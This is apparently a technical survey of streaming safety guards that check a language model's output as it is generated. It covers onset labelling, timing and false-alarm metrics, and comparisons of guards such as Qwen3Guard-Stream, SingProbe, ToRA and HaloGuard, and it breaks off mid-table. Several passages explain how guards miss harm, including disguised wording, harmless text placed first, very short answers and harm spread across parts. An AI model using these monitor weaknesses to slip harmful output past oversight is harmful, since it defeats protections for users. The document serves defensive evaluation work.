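In tests, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 blocked attacks almost as well as a text guard made from Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining the two worked better than either alone, partly because they made different mistakes. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text guard did.

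Anthropic's production design runs the probe on every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to the text guard. In a month-long trial on real traffic that ended in January 2026, about 5.5% of traffic went to the text guard, and the system flagged 0.05%. It used 3.5% as much computation as the previous system. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break it and found one serious vulnerability, which didn't work on all the target questions.

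ADTGuard also reads the protected model's activations. For each token, it selects four layers and, unlike a linear probe, tracks how the evidence changes across layers and over time. This added 2.33 milliseconds per token to an 8-billion-parameter model, increasing the total time to read the prompt and generate a 1,024-token answer from 19.3 to 21.7 seconds.

On four of five datasets, ADTGuard had a higher F1 than four text guards that Wei and colleagues had adapted to the same data, but its lead was less than one point on three of those four. On the fifth, Qwen3Guard-Stream led by more than four points. An operator gives up portability for ADTGuard's modest gain in accuracy, because Wei and colleagues trained a separate detector for each combination of model and dataset. Their results therefore don't show how one detector would perform on unfamiliar requests.

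Text guards are easier to move between models. Kavumba and colleagues reused StreamGuard's training targets for guards built on Gemma and Qwen models, which split text into different tokens. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma guard missed only 3.5% of the unsafe answers in the timing test. The text guards they measured took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, which is between about a quarter and almost all of the time an 8-billion-parameter model took to write a token.

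NExT-Guard falls between the two types, because it reads activations inside a text guard and not inside the protected model. Fang and colleagues start with a guard trained on finished answers and use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. They compare complete safe and unsafe answers and score each feature $j$ by

$$s_j=\frac{\mu_{\text{unsafe}}-\mu_{\text{safe}}}{\sigma_{\text{unsafe}}+\sigma_{\text{safe}}},$$

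where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the feature's peak activation in each group. They typically keep the 32 features with the highest scores. The risk at each new token is the sum of those features' activations, each multiplied by its score $s_j$.

This needs no labels on individual tokens and no access to the protected model. It also suggests that a guard designed for finished answers already detects useful evidence while processing the text, even though its final verdict is unreliable when the answer is incomplete.

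NExT-Guard averaged an F1 of 84.3 on three datasets of answers, compared with 77.0 for the best other streaming guard. But its whole lead comes from one dataset, SafeRLHF, where it scored 88.8 and the best of the other guards scored 63.7. On the other two datasets, it averaged about 82, while the smaller of the two leading Qwen3Guard-Stream models averaged about 84.

Every guard needs the user's prompt as well as the answer, because an attacker can tell a model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings" so that the answer looks harmless by itself. Cunningham and colleagues compared a system that checked the prompt and the answer separately with one that read them together. People found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the first system and 2 in 226,000 on the second. The second system's rate was about half as high, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because only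 two vulnerabilities were found in that system.

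## Who decides where harm begins, and how is a streaming guard scored?

A language model usually labels the point where harm begins, using a rule that the developers chose, and people check a sample of its labels. Different rules can place that point a sentence or more apart, so a stop that is on time under one rule can be late or premature under another. A guard's score should cover how many unsafe answers it flags, how soon it flags them, and how many safe answers it interrupts.

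### Why an onset is hard to place

FineHarm, the dataset behind SCM, includes an answer to a prompt that asks for some numbers to be sorted, a poem about the ocean, an explanation of how to hack into someone's email and a breakfast suggestion. The answer gives the sorted numbers and the poem, then condemns hacking but continues, "However, for the sake of information, here are some steps". The first step is to find the victim's email address, and the second is to guess or crack the password.

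Reasonable people could put the onset at "However", where the answer changes direction, or at the first step, where the instructions begin. They could also choose the second step, because finding an email address is harmless by itself. Single words don't settle the question, since "crack" and "password" also appear in advice on keeping accounts secure. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from a security team at Ant Group, introduces a test for streaming guards called SingStreamBench. It points out that a single token may have no stable safety label, because harm often comes from the way words combine.

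The Qwen team found that people often disagreed when they labelled individual tokens, so for its timing test it asked them to pick the earliest sentence at which an answer became unsafe or controversial. It then dropped answers with inconsistent labels, which left the 813 ordinary answers that StreamGuard's developers also used and 569 that include a model's reasoning. Dropping disputed answers makes the labels more reliable but removes hard cases, so guards probably score better on this test than they would in use.

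Fang and colleagues chose their 300 answers because the unsafe parts were easy to locate, and their annotators marked only explicitly risky content. This may partly explain why SCM and Qwen3Guard-Stream seemed to stop too early on those answers. Li and colleagues describe an answer that calls poaching illegal, then says "However" and offers a guide to it. SCM treats "However" as a warning sign. Stopping there would be premature under the explicit-content rule, but most users would welcome it.

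### Four ways to label an onset

The table compares the work each method needs for a 600-token answer with 24 sentences.

| Method | Where it is used | Work per answer | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the content words in harmful sentences | FineHarm | One labelling pass by a language model | Harmless words get a harmful label |
| Sample continuations of each prefix, then ask a judge | Qwen3Guard-Stream | Thousands of continuations | The onset moves with the choice of models |
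| Judge growing prefixes, one sentence at a time | SingStreamBench | Up to 24 judgments | The onset is up to a sentence early |
| Write the safe and harmful parts separately | SingStreamBench | One new safe passage | The join comes before the harm |

#### Marking content words

Li and colleagues started with about 43,600 answers, some of them from a model without safety training. A language model split each answer into sentences and labelled each sentence harmful or harmless. Li and colleagues then used a grammatical tagger to find the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the harmful sentences, and labelled those words harmful. In harmful answers to harmful prompts, 32.8% of the words have this label.

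This takes little effort, but it marks too much. In "find the victim's email address", the word "email" would count as harmful. The labelling model also had instructions to mark sensitive sentences, not only harmful ones, which probably led to more false labels.

The size of the dataset supports this suspicion. Li and colleagues kept a harmless answer only if the model had labelled every sentence in it harmless, and the number of harmless answers fell from 29,564 to 16,245. If that filter caused the whole drop, the model had labelled at least one sentence harmful in 45% of the answers that were supposed to be harmless. Some of the original labels may have been wrong, but the filter probably also removed many harmless answers on sensitive subjects, which are the most likely to cause false alarms. False alarm rates measured on FineHarm may therefore be too low.

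Li and colleagues had tried two other ways to find harmful words. In one, they looked for words whose probability differed sharply between a safety-trained model and an uncensored version of it. In the other, they asked GPT-4o-mini to make an answer harmless by deleting as few words as possible. Neither gave reasonable labels when the researchers checked by hand. They then trained the middle-sized SCM on each set of labels and compared macro F1 on whole answers. It scored 97.9% with labels from the grammatical method, 89.9% with those from the probability method and 92.8% with those from the deletion method.

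This comparison shows that the grammatical labels train a good classifier of whole answers. It is only weak evidence that the labels mark the right words, because nobody compared them with human labels for individual words. The SingProbe team later inspected FineHarm by hand and reported "substantial noise" in its detailed labels, but gave no error rate. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their method may miss harm that depends on context.

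#### Sampling continuations

The Qwen team required at least 85% of a prefix's continuations to be unsafe or controversial because that threshold matched human labels well in a pilot. The judge is necessary because some models will write something harmful after almost any opening, which makes harmless words look dangerous.

Because the label never changes back to safe, it would also cover the breakfast recipe at the end of the email example. This suits a guard that should already have stopped the answer. FineHarm, however, could label the recipe's words harmless, so the two methods can give the same token opposite labels even if they agree on where the harm begins.

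The main drawback is the amount of computation. StreamGuard's training used 16 continuations per prefix. At that rate, labeling a 600-token answer takes 9,600 continuations, or about 2.9 million tokens of new text if each one brings the answer to 600 tokens.

Kavumba and colleagues found that StreamGuard works with far fewer labelled prefixes than their main version used. When they labelled roughly every eighth prefix, it stopped 93.1% of unsafe answers on time, compared with 92.6% for the main version. But StreamGuard is trained to forecast risk, so it doesn't need the exact onset of harm. For a guard that does, checking only every eighth prefix could place the onset up to seven tokens late.

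As with StreamGuard's targets, the onset depends on the choice of models. The more often the models refuse, the later the onset will be.

#### Judging growing prefixes

For SingStreamBench, the language model Kimi-K2.6 judges the first sentence of an answer, then the first two together, and so on until it finds an unsafe prefix. The onset is the start of the sentence that made the prefix unsafe. This method can recognise harm that builds up over several sentences, because the judge always sees the earlier text. But the recorded onset is too early if the harmful words come at the end of that sentence.

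People checked all 210 answers in the core version of the test, while a larger version has 2,428. *Run One, Get Two* (2026), which introduces a streaming guard called ToRA, points out that the language model used as the judge also helped label SingProbe's training data. SingProbe may have learned some of the judge's mistakes, so a test that repeats those mistakes would favour it.

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also labels prefixes, but adds an "uncertain" label for text that shows signs of risk without enough evidence to call it unsafe. That seems a fair label for the email answer at "However". A consistency check in its dataset, StreamSafe, prevents a prefix from being labelled safe if a shorter prefix of the same answer was labelled unsafe, unless someone corrects the earlier label. In the paper's main streaming tests, "uncertain" counts as unsafe, which favours early stops.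 Counting it as safe would reduce false alarms but delay some stops.

#### Writing the parts separately

The SingProbe team also built answers with a known structure. For some, a model wrote safe background information or a disclaimer, which the team placed before an existing unsafe answer. For others, the team combined one unsafe question with up to three safe ones, so that the harmless answers come first. Both methods take little effort and produce answers in which harm begins late, which are rare in ordinary safety datasets.

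An unsafe answer may open with a harmless sentence, so harm doesn't always begin where the two parts join. Kimi-K2.6 therefore still judges the combined text sentence by sentence, and its verdict sets the recorded onset of harm. The style or subject may also change at the join, and a guard could learn to react to that change instead of to the harm.

#### Do onset labels make guards better?

Training on harm onsets seems to make guards faster, with little effect on how many unsafe answers they catch. ToRA normally learns from onsets supplied by a larger model. With thresholds set to allow false alarms on 5% of safe answers, it caught 83.6% of unsafe answers with a median delay of 5 tokens. A version trained without those onsets caught 85.0%, but its median delay was 25 tokens. These results come from a single pilot run, so the small difference in detection may be chance, but the difference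 in delay is large.

### Measuring how soon a guard reacts

Let $f_j$ be the number of the sentence at which a guard first flags unsafe answer $j$, with $f_j=\infty$ if it never does. Yu and colleagues measure detection within the first $K$ sentences as

$$\text{Det@}K=\frac{\text{number of unsafe answers with } f_j\le K}{\text{number of unsafe answers}}.$$

Their mean first detection is the average of $f_j$ over the unsafe answers that the guard detected:

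$$\text{MFDS}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{j\in D}f_j,$$

where $D$ is the set of detected answers.

Both measures count from the start of the answer rather than from the onset of harm. To count towards Det@2 on the email example, a guard would have to stop the answer near the beginning, long before it mentions hacking. A guard that reacts to the prompt alone could therefore score better than one that correctly waits for the harm. These measures make most sense for answers that are unsafe from the first sentence or two.

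The mean also leaves out missed answers, which can make a worse guard look faster. Suppose one guard flags four unsafe answers at sentences 1, 1, 2 and 8, so its mean is 3. Another flags the first three at the same points and misses the fourth. Its mean is 1.3, although it flagged no answer earlier than the first guard.

Yu and colleagues' software ends a sentence at every comma, full stop, question mark and exclamation mark. These "sentences" average about 10 tokens, so detection within two sentences means detection within about 20 tokens. The software also doesn't recognise decimals, so it would split "2.5 mg" in two.

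Kavumba and colleagues measure timing against the labelled sentence. If $f_i$ is now the token at which the guard stops answer $i$, $e_i$ is the last token of the labelled sentence and $T_i$ is the last token of the answer, the result is

$$\begin{cases}\text{on time} & \text{if } f_i\le e_i,\\ \text{late} & \text{if } e_i<f_i\le T_i,\\ \text{missed} & \text{if the guard never stops the answer.}\end{cases}$$

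The three results are then shares of all unsafe answers and add up to 100%. Guards split text into tokens differently, so Kavumba and colleagues count every guard's position in Qwen tokens.

### Start or end of the sentence?

Kavumba and colleagues set the onset of harm at the end of the unsafe sentence because such a sentence often opens with neutral words, and the label doesn't identify the word that makes it unsafe. Suppose the sentence runs from token 41 to token 70 and the guard stops at token 52. The stop is on time if the onset is the end of the sentence, but 11 tokens late if the onset is the start.

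This choice determines almost the whole score on the 813 answers in the Qwen team's test. The first sentence is the unsafe one in 91% of them (about 740), so an onset at the start of the unsafe sentence would be the first token. The guards needed two unsafe tokens in a row, so they couldn't stop before the second token and would all be late on those answers. StreamGuard's on-time score would fall from 92.6% to 9% at most.

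Neither number describes what a user would see. The high one comes from counting a stop as a success even after almost a full sentence of unsafe text, and the low one from counting a stop at the second token as a failure. It would be more informative to report the delay in tokens from a stated onset and the share of missed answers.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* also uses a stricter measure, the exact hit, which requires the first flagged token to fall inside the labelled sentence. Qwen3Guard-Stream achieved this on about 86% of the answers. A guard that correctly predicts harm one sentence early would be on time but would not get an exact hit, so the measure is poorly suited to guards that forecast harm. This matters little on this test because there is rarely an earlier sentence to flag.

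### Scoring answers or scoring tokens

AUC normally compares one score per answer, but a streaming guard gives many. For answer-level AUC, the SingProbe team uses the highest score anywhere in the answer. If $s_t$ is the score at token $t$, this is

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{answer}}=\Pr\big(\max_t s_t^{\text{unsafe answer}}>\max_t s_t^{\text{safe answer}}\big),$$

with ties counting half. Token-level AUC compares individual tokens instead:

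$$\text{AUC}_{\text{token}}=\Pr\big(s^{\text{unsafe token}}>s^{\text{safe token}}\big),$$

again with ties counting half.

Suppose an unsafe answer has eight safe tokens followed by two unsafe ones, and a guard scores all ten at 0.9. It scores all ten tokens of a safe answer at 0.1. Its answer-level AUC is a perfect 1, because the guard scores the unsafe answer higher than the safe one. Its token-level AUC is only 14/18, or 0.78, because the guard gives the two unsafe tokens the same score as the eight safe ones before them.

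The two measures can also rank real guards differently. Among five guards that read a model's activations, one trained with a method called Kelp had the best average answer-level AUC (0.991) and the worst average token-level AUC (0.919).

Token-level AUC is better suited to questions about timing, but label errors affect it directly. FineHarm's original word labels mark "the" as safe even in the middle of a harmful instruction, so a guard that correctly gives the whole instruction a high score would get a lower AUC.

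### How false alarms accumulate

The streaming false positive rate is

$$\text{SFPR}=\frac{\text{number of safe answers flagged at one or more prefixes}}{\text{number of safe answers}}.$$

The share of safe answers that a guard wrongly interrupts rises with the length of the answers. If each token had an independent 0.01% chance of a false flag, a guard that stops at the first flag would interrupt about 1% of safe answers with 100 tokens, 9.5% of those with 1,000 ($1-0.9999^{1000}$) and 39% of those with 5,000. To interrupt only 1% of the 1,000-token answers, it could falsely flag no more than about one token in 100,000.

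Yu and colleagues' results show that a guard can score well on complete answers and still raise many false alarms on a stream. Their StreamSafe test has 683 safe answers and 517 unsafe or uncertain ones. Llama Guard 3, which was built for finished answers, had an F1 of 91.8% when given the full answers. That score means it wrongly flagged at most about 14% of the safe ones. When it was run on every prefix, it flagged 59.4% of the safe answers at least once. The guard's lack of training on fragments probably explains some of the increase.

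#### Why errors cluster

Neighbouring prefixes are very similar, so a guard that misclassifies a paragraph about overdose prevention will probably give high scores to many tokens in a row. Some subjects also cause more errors than others, so the false flags will be concentrated in certain answers.

The number of safe answers a guard interrupts can depend heavily on whether its false flags are clustered. If a guard falsely flags 0.01% of the tokens in 1,000 safe answers of 1,000 tokens each, it raises 100 false flags. These interrupt about 95 answers if the errors are independent, but only 5 if they come in runs of 20, with one run per affected answer.

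If the errors were independent, a rule that requires two flags in a row would almost never stop any of these answers, but if they came in runs of 20, it would still stop all 5. For the base version of HaloGuard 2.0, Lenin and colleagues set a mixed rule of one score of at least 0.91 or three in a row of at least 0.86. Such a rule can avoid a false alarm from an isolated, moderately high score, but not when the guard wrongly gives high scores throughout a passage.

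The same users may also run into these errors repeatedly. A nurse who often asks about overdoses could see one answer after another cut off, and asking again may not help if the new answer uses similar words. An average over all users would hide this repetition.

Clustering also means that a million tokens from 1,000 answers are closer to 1,000 separate tests than to a million. If a guard interrupts 5 of those answers, its true interruption rate could plausibly be from about 0.2% to 1.2%. Evaluators should therefore count interrupted answers directly instead of estimating them from a token error rate.

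#### Comparing guards at the same false alarm rate

A guard can always react sooner if it is allowed more false alarms, so *Run One, Get Two* compares guards with their thresholds set to give the same false alarm rate.

| Guard | Unsafe answers caught at 5% false alarms | Median delay at 5% | Median delay at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToRA | 83.6% | 5 tokens | 8.3 tokens |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 84.7% | 7 tokens | 17 tokens |
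| SingProbe | 71.8% | 7 tokens | 12 tokens |

For Qwen3Guard-Stream, lowering the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% more than doubled the delay. ToRA's delays were shorter, perhaps partly because it stops after one high score, while Qwen3Guard-Stream needs two unsafe tokens in a row.

Even at a fixed false alarm rate, the share of unsafe answers a guard catches depends on which safe answers the evaluators use to set that rate. Kavumba and colleagues found that the largest Qwen3Guard-Stream caught 92.1% of the same 813 unsafe answers, with a false alarm rate of 4.6% on XSTest's harmless answers. It caught about seven percentage points fewer in the ToRA comparison, at nearly the same nominal false alarm rate. A different set of safe answers could produce a gap like this, but the two tests may also have used different versions or settings of the guard.

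## Which failures does a score on finished answers hide?

A guard can score well on finished answers and still react to the prompt instead of the answer, interrupt many safe answers partway, or flag the answers it should catch at the wrong point. Researchers have found these problems by comparing two answers to the same prompt and by scoring guards on every prefix.

### A guard that judged the prompt

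Lenin and colleagues built 332 pairs of answers to test HaloGuard 2.0. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, but one turns harmful partway through and its safe twin never does. A guard handles the pair correctly if it flags only the unsafe answer. HaloGuard's training has two stages, and these are the results after the first:

| Flagged the unsafe answer? | Flagged the safe twin? | Share of pairs | Number of pairs |
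|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 13.9% | 46 |
| Yes | Yes | 45.8% | 152 |
| No | No | 40.4% | 134 |
| No | Yes | 0% | 0 |

The guard caught 59.6% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 45.8% of the safe ones. Those rates are poor, but we can't tell why without comparing the safe and unsafe answers to each prompt. If the guard had judged the two answers independently at those rates, it would have flagged only the safe one in about 61 pairs, but it did so in none. Lenin and colleagues conclude that the guard was basing its decisions on the prompt, which both answers share.

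Twins can also share a topic and vocabulary, so the pairs alone don't rule out a guard that reacts to alarming words in the answer. The timing is better evidence, because the guard first flagged the unsafe answers a median of 40 tokens before the onset. A forecasting guard could rightly flag that early, but only if the text so far differed usefully from the safe twin, and this guard usually gave both twins the same verdict.

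An intermediate version of the guard showed the same pattern on ordinary benchmarks, where 37.4% of its false alarms came within the first three tokens. At the first token, its score was 0.59 for safe answers that it would wrongly flag and 0.24 for other safe answers. Most of this gap must come from the prompt, because a single token carries so little information.

The first-stage guard didn't ignore answers completely, though. On the HarmBench test, where all the requests are harmful but half the answers are safe, it flagged 84.5% of the unsafe answers and none of the safe ones. That gives an F1 of 91.6%, which on its own would suggest an excellent guard. Many of the safe answers may be plain refusals, which are easy to recognise from their first words.

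### Why the guard learned this shortcut

The first-stage training data contained 144,721 unsafe answers, and 97.8% of them were harmful from the first token. The harmful answers came from models with weakened safety training, which tend to comply immediately. The guard therefore had to predict "unsafe" from the prompt alone, and its best score was the share of answers to similar prompts that were unsafe. About 264,000 of the training answers were responses to harmful prompts. If nearly all the unsafe answers were among them, about 55% of those responses were unsafe, and the best opening score would be about 0.55 after a harmful prompt and close to zero after a harmless one.

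Lenin and colleagues tried to teach the guard when to act by giving tokens near the onset of unsafe content five times the usual weight. But the extra weight applied only to unsafe answers that begin safely, and the data had just 3,122 of those.

Adding safe answers on sensitive topics didn't fix the problem either. In one experiment, the team relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding matching unsafe ones. The false alarm rate halved, but recall fell by 17 percentage points because the guard began to classify whole topics as safe.

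### The repair and its cost

The second stage uses 106,043 new answers and pairs each safe answer with an unsafe one of similar vocabulary and length. About half of the unsafe answers begin with safe text, such as a caveat or a refusal.

Matched-pair tests can also be misleading. In an earlier attempt by Lenin and colleagues, different models wrote the safe and unsafe twins in each pair. The guard's accuracy on matched pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but its average F1 on six ordinary benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. The guard had probably learned, at least in part, to recognise each model's writing style, so Lenin and colleagues switched to having the same model write both twins.

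The team trained a copy of the first-stage guard on the new answers, then averaged the parameters of the two models. The resulting guard has an average F1 of 83.6% on the six benchmarks, up from 72.8%, and 38% fewer false alarms.

Averaging makes the guard worse at catching harm that begins partway through an answer. In an earlier round, the retrained copy alone had a recall of 72.6% on such harm, compared with 47.6% for the averaged model. But the averaged model had a higher average F1, at 81.0% compared with 76.3%. An operator who chose by F1 alone would pick the guard that misses more of this harm.

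Lenin and colleagues warn that the matched pairs favour guards trained on the second-stage data, because the same process produced both. The pairs share no prompts with the training data, but they may still share its style. The six benchmarks aren't fully independent either, because the team used the guard's errors on them to help decide which new answers to create. The team excluded copies of the test answers, but the guard was still trained on similar cases. In discussing streaming, the team gives a matched-pair score for the first-stage guard but not for the released one, so the size of the improvement on this test is unclear.

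### How well can a guard score without the answer?

A simple check for this shortcut is to remove the answer and see how much of the score remains. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) collected 41,944 answers from seven open models to about 6,000 prompts. They trained five classifiers on prompts with complete answers, then tested each classifier with and without the answers.

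Four of the five classifiers reached an F1 of 0.53 to 0.54 from the prompt alone and 0.65 to 0.70 with the full answer. More than half of the answers they would have blocked from the prompt alone were safe. The fifth, a version of Llama Guard 3, had the highest score of the five with the full answer, 0.81, but the lowest without it, 0.13.

A guard that judges only the prompt can't predict how a particular model will respond. In this collection, 53% of the prompts had a malicious label, but only 8.5% (509 prompts) led any of the seven models to give a harmful answer. Of those 509, 159 produced a harmful answer from just one model and 18 from all seven. The two percentages differ partly because some of the labels mark attempts to override a model's instructions rather than requests for harmful information.

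### Equal scores on finished answers, different results on a stream

Some guards do read the answer but give unreliable scores before it is finished. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, tested for this by scoring guards once on the last token's verdict alone and once by counting an answer as flagged if any token was flagged. Their own guard, Kelp, is a small classifier that reads the protected model's activations.

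Two versions of Kelp had almost the same F1 on finished answers to one set of prompts, 0.843 and 0.846, but scored 0.509 and 0.833 when a flag at any token counted. The weaker version was trained only on the correct verdict at the last token, so its training didn't penalise false flags earlier in the answer. The better version was also trained to score the first ten tokens as safe and to avoid needless changes in its score.

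The difference was even larger in an experiment with ToRA, the guard in *Run One, Get Two*. When trained with labels only at the last token, ToRA caught 19.9% of unsafe answers on a stream, with its threshold set to allow false alarms on 5% of safe answers. When trained with labels at 128 more positions in each answer, it caught 83.5%. F1 on finished answers, the usual score, stayed near 81.5% throughout, so it didn't reflect the improvement on streams.

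F1 can also hide early stops. Fang and colleagues measured an average F1 of 75.7% for the largest Qwen3Guard-Stream and 77.7% for the version that reads finished answers. That two-point difference does not show that the streaming version tended to flag answers before the point where reviewers marked the harm.

Counting a flag at any token has its own weakness. On one test with images, three other guards in the Kelp comparison scored 0.7097, 0.7097 and 0.7096. If a share $p$ of the answers is harmful, a guard that flags everything has a precision of $p$ and a recall of 1, so

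$$F_1=\frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

A guard that flags every answer has an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the share of answers that are harmful. This equals 0.7097 when $p$ is 55%. The three guards probably flagged nearly every answer, which would make them useless in a product. Their scores on finished answers were only slightly higher, at 0.713 to 0.764, so the change in F1 wouldn't reveal the problem, but a separate false alarm rate would.

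### What SingStreamBench tests

The *SingProbe Technical Report* introduces a test designed to separate several of these failures. SingStreamBench has six tiers:

| Tier | Prompt | Answer | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Original | Original | None in particular (the baseline) |
| 1 | Unsafe | A safe refusal | Flagging an answer because of its prompt |
| 2 | Original | A safe opening that continues safely | Flagging an opening that could also lead to harm |
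| 3 | Original | Background or a disclaimer, then unsafe text | Missing the change or reacting too late |
| 4 | Original, with background text added | The original unsafe answer | Losing track of the risk because of a long prompt |
| 5 | One unsafe question and up to three safe ones | Safe text, then unsafe text | Confusing the safe parts with the unsafe part |

Tiers 1 and 2 are especially useful because all their answers are safe. A guard that flags every unsafe prompt fails tier 1, and one that treats a suspicious opening as proof of harm fails tier 2.

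SingProbe compares four training methods using the same data and underlying model, and includes the released Qwen3Guard-Stream for reference. The averages cover SingStreamBench, its larger version, and FineHarm, which has a label for each word.

| Guard | Answer-level AUC, average | Token-level AUC, average | Token-level AUC, SingStreamBench | Token-level AUC, FineHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelp | 0.991 | 0.919 | 0.909 | 0.951 |
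| SingProbe | 0.989 | 0.948 | 0.960 | 0.955 |
| Anthropic's newer method | 0.988 | 0.948 | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| Equal weight on every token | 0.974 | 0.923 | 0.918 | 0.947 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (8 billion parameters) | 0.964 | 0.889 | 0.868 | 0.955 |

Kelp's training may explain why it is the best guard at the answer level but the worst of the four matched guards at the token level. Kelp is trained to score the first ten tokens as safe and the last ten to match the label of the whole answer. For the tokens in between, the training discourages changes in the score but doesn't specify where the score should rise.

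The choice of test matters as much as the choice of measure. SingProbe and Qwen3Guard-Stream have the same token-level AUC on FineHarm, but their AUCs differ by nine points on SingStreamBench. SingStreamBench is designed to have safe text before the harm, so a guard that reacts too soon gives high harm scores to many safe tokens.

The comparison among the four matched guards is reasonably fair because they share training data, although the team made its own versions of Kelp and Anthropic's method. The comparison with Qwen3Guard-Stream is less reliable because the four guards, unlike it, trained on data labelled partly by SingStreamBench's judge.

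### The best guard depends on the test

*Run One, Get Two* compares ToRA, SingProbe and Qwen3Guard-Stream, each monitoring the same model with 0.6 billion parameters. All the streaming rows except the last come from the 813 unsafe answers in the Qwen team's timing test.

| Measure | ToRA | Qwen3Guard-Stream | SingProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average F1 on eight sets of answers | 81.4% | 80.4% | 77.6% |
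| Unsafe answers caught at 5% false alarms | 83.6% | 84.7% | 71.8% |
| Unsafe answers caught at 1% false alarms | 59.5% | 61.0% | 48.5% |
| First flag inside the unsafe part, at 5% | 75.6% | 77.1% | 61.5% |
| First flag inside the unsafe part, at 1% | 50.2% | 43.3% | 37.0% |
| Answer-level AUC on SingStreamBench | 0.928 | 0.945 | 0.986 |

ToRA leads on ordinary F1, Qwen3Guard-Stream catches slightly more unsafe answers in the timing test, and SingProbe is clearly ahead on SingStreamBench. The shared labelling model may favour SingProbe there, but answer-level AUC doesn't use the onset labels, and two other models also had to agree with the labels on the original answers. SingProbe may also lead because its training data includes both safe and harmful answers to the same unsafe prompts, so it was trained on cases like those in tier 1.

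The false alarm limit changes the ranking too. At a 5% limit, Qwen3Guard-Stream is slightly more likely than ToRA to place its first flag inside the unsafe part. At 1%, ToRA leads by about seven percentage points. The stricter limit also slows Qwen3Guard-Stream more than it slows ToRA.

The researchers also checked each threshold on safe answers from another dataset, BeaverTails. The thresholds were meant to flag at most 5% of safe answers, but Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 8.6% of these, ToRA 8.3% and SingProbe 4.8%. SingProbe's detection rate may therefore be lower partly because its false-positive limit was stricter in practice. An operator would need to set the threshold using safe answers from the actual product.

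### Blind spots in streaming tests

Most unsafe answers in public safety datasets become harmful near the start, according to the *SingProbe Technical Report*. The Qwen team's timing test has the same bias. A guard that flags harmful prompts almost immediately will look fast and accurate on these answers. Adding a set of safe answers won't necessarily expose the problem, because if they all respond to harmless requests, a guard that is good at judging prompts can do well on both sets.

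This bias can also make early decisions look easier than they are. Mishra and colleagues found that their classifiers needed only about 30% of an answer to reach 85% to 95% of their full performance, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve. That is encouraging for answers that comply at once, but the classifiers can't detect harm that hasn't appeared yet, and the researchers acknowledge that an attacker could put harmless text first. They tested the classifiers at fixed points without stopping any answers, so the results don't show how often a working system would interrupt safe ones.

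Recall can also hide a guard's failure to catch very short harmful answers. If someone asks whether a dangerous dose is safe, the whole harmful answer may be "Yes". A rule that needs three high scores in a row can't flag a one-word answer, however high the guard scores it. If such answers make up 1% of the unsafe answers in a test, missing all of them lowers recall by only one percentage point.

Lenin and colleagues required their English guard to be able to stop an answer after a single token. It stops an answer when one score reaches 0.975 or two in a row reach 0.70. Their multilingual guard needs three high scores in a row, so it can't flag harmful answers of one or two tokens.

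Guards are also harder to compare when they use different stopping rules, as ToRA and Qwen3Guard-Stream do. Running both guards under both rules, at the same false alarm rate, would show how much of ToRA's speed comes from its rule.

Some apparent failures come from disputed labels. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 benchmark errors made by an intermediate version of HaloGuard. They judged 66.6% to be real mistakes by the guard, but attributed 19.4% to wrong labels and 18.1% to differences between the benchmark's safety policy and their own, with some errors having two causes. They were judging their own guard against their own policy, so these shares may be too favourable to the guard. Even so, small differences between guards on such benchmarks could easily come from the labels.

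### Harm that appears only in the whole

Finer tests can miss harm that no single part contains. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Implicit Harm*, studied this problem in video. One of their examples, from TikTok, uses a sequence of ordinary scenes to make a racist comparison. If $S$ is 1 for harmful material and 0 for harmless material, and $V_1,\dots,V_k$ are the parts of a video, the problem is that

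$$S(V_1)=\dots=S(V_k)=0,\qquad\text{but}\qquad S(V_1,\dots,V_k)=1.$$

The definition also covers videos in which only some parts combine to cause harm, and videos whose pictures and sound are harmless separately but harmful together.

Wang and colleagues checked that people see the harm by showing complete videos to one group and isolated, shuffled parts to another. For videos that spread the harm over several scenes, the first group judged 96.25% of the harmful videos harmful, while the second group judged only 2.5% harmful. For videos collected from social media, the figures were 93.75% and 6.25%. The second group's figures are low partly because the researchers selected videos whose parts looked harmless. The study therefore shows that such harm exists, but not how common it is.

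The same problem could arise in text if an answer's sentences were each safe alone but harmful together. A test that labels each sentence separately would mark them all safe. Such an answer would also break the rule in the Streaming Content Monitor's training that a harmful answer must contain at least one harmful token. A guard that judges growing prefixes has a better chance of catching the harm, because it still has the earlier text when the part that completes the harmful meaning arrives.

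Models can miss harm even when they see a complete video. When harm was spread over several scenes, Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 17.9% of the harmful videos, Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 20.7% and GPT-5.4 detected 11.2%. With guidance from the study's list of harm categories, the rates rose to 44.3%, 38.3% and 14.5%. All three models passed at least 97% of the harmless videos, so a test made up mostly of harmless material would have given them high accuracy.

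These models are no longer the newest, and training seems to reduce the weakness. Wang and colleagues trained several models on their videos, with explanations of how the parts combine. Detection rose by more than 60 percentage points in the strongest of these models, with no increase in errors on harmless videos.

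## How much text should be checked before it is shown?

For an ordinary chat product, holding back about a sentence at a time is reasonable. At 50 tokens a second, this delays the first words by a fraction of a second, and it keeps most unsafe text off the screen if the guard detects harm quickly. If a single leaked passage could do serious damage, it is safer to hold the whole answer, although Lenin and colleagues point out that this gives up the speed advantage of streaming. In both cases, the guard should check the prompt and everything written so far, because harmful content can span more than one chunk.

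### One answer under seven release policies

Suppose a model writes a 600-token answer at 50 tokens a second, which takes 12 seconds. The answer becomes unsafe at token 305. The guard detects the harm after reading eight unsafe tokens, at token 312. For now, assume its checks take no time.

| Release policy | Unsafe tokens the user sees | Wait for the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Show at once, check the finished answer, then withdraw it | 296 | 0.02 s |
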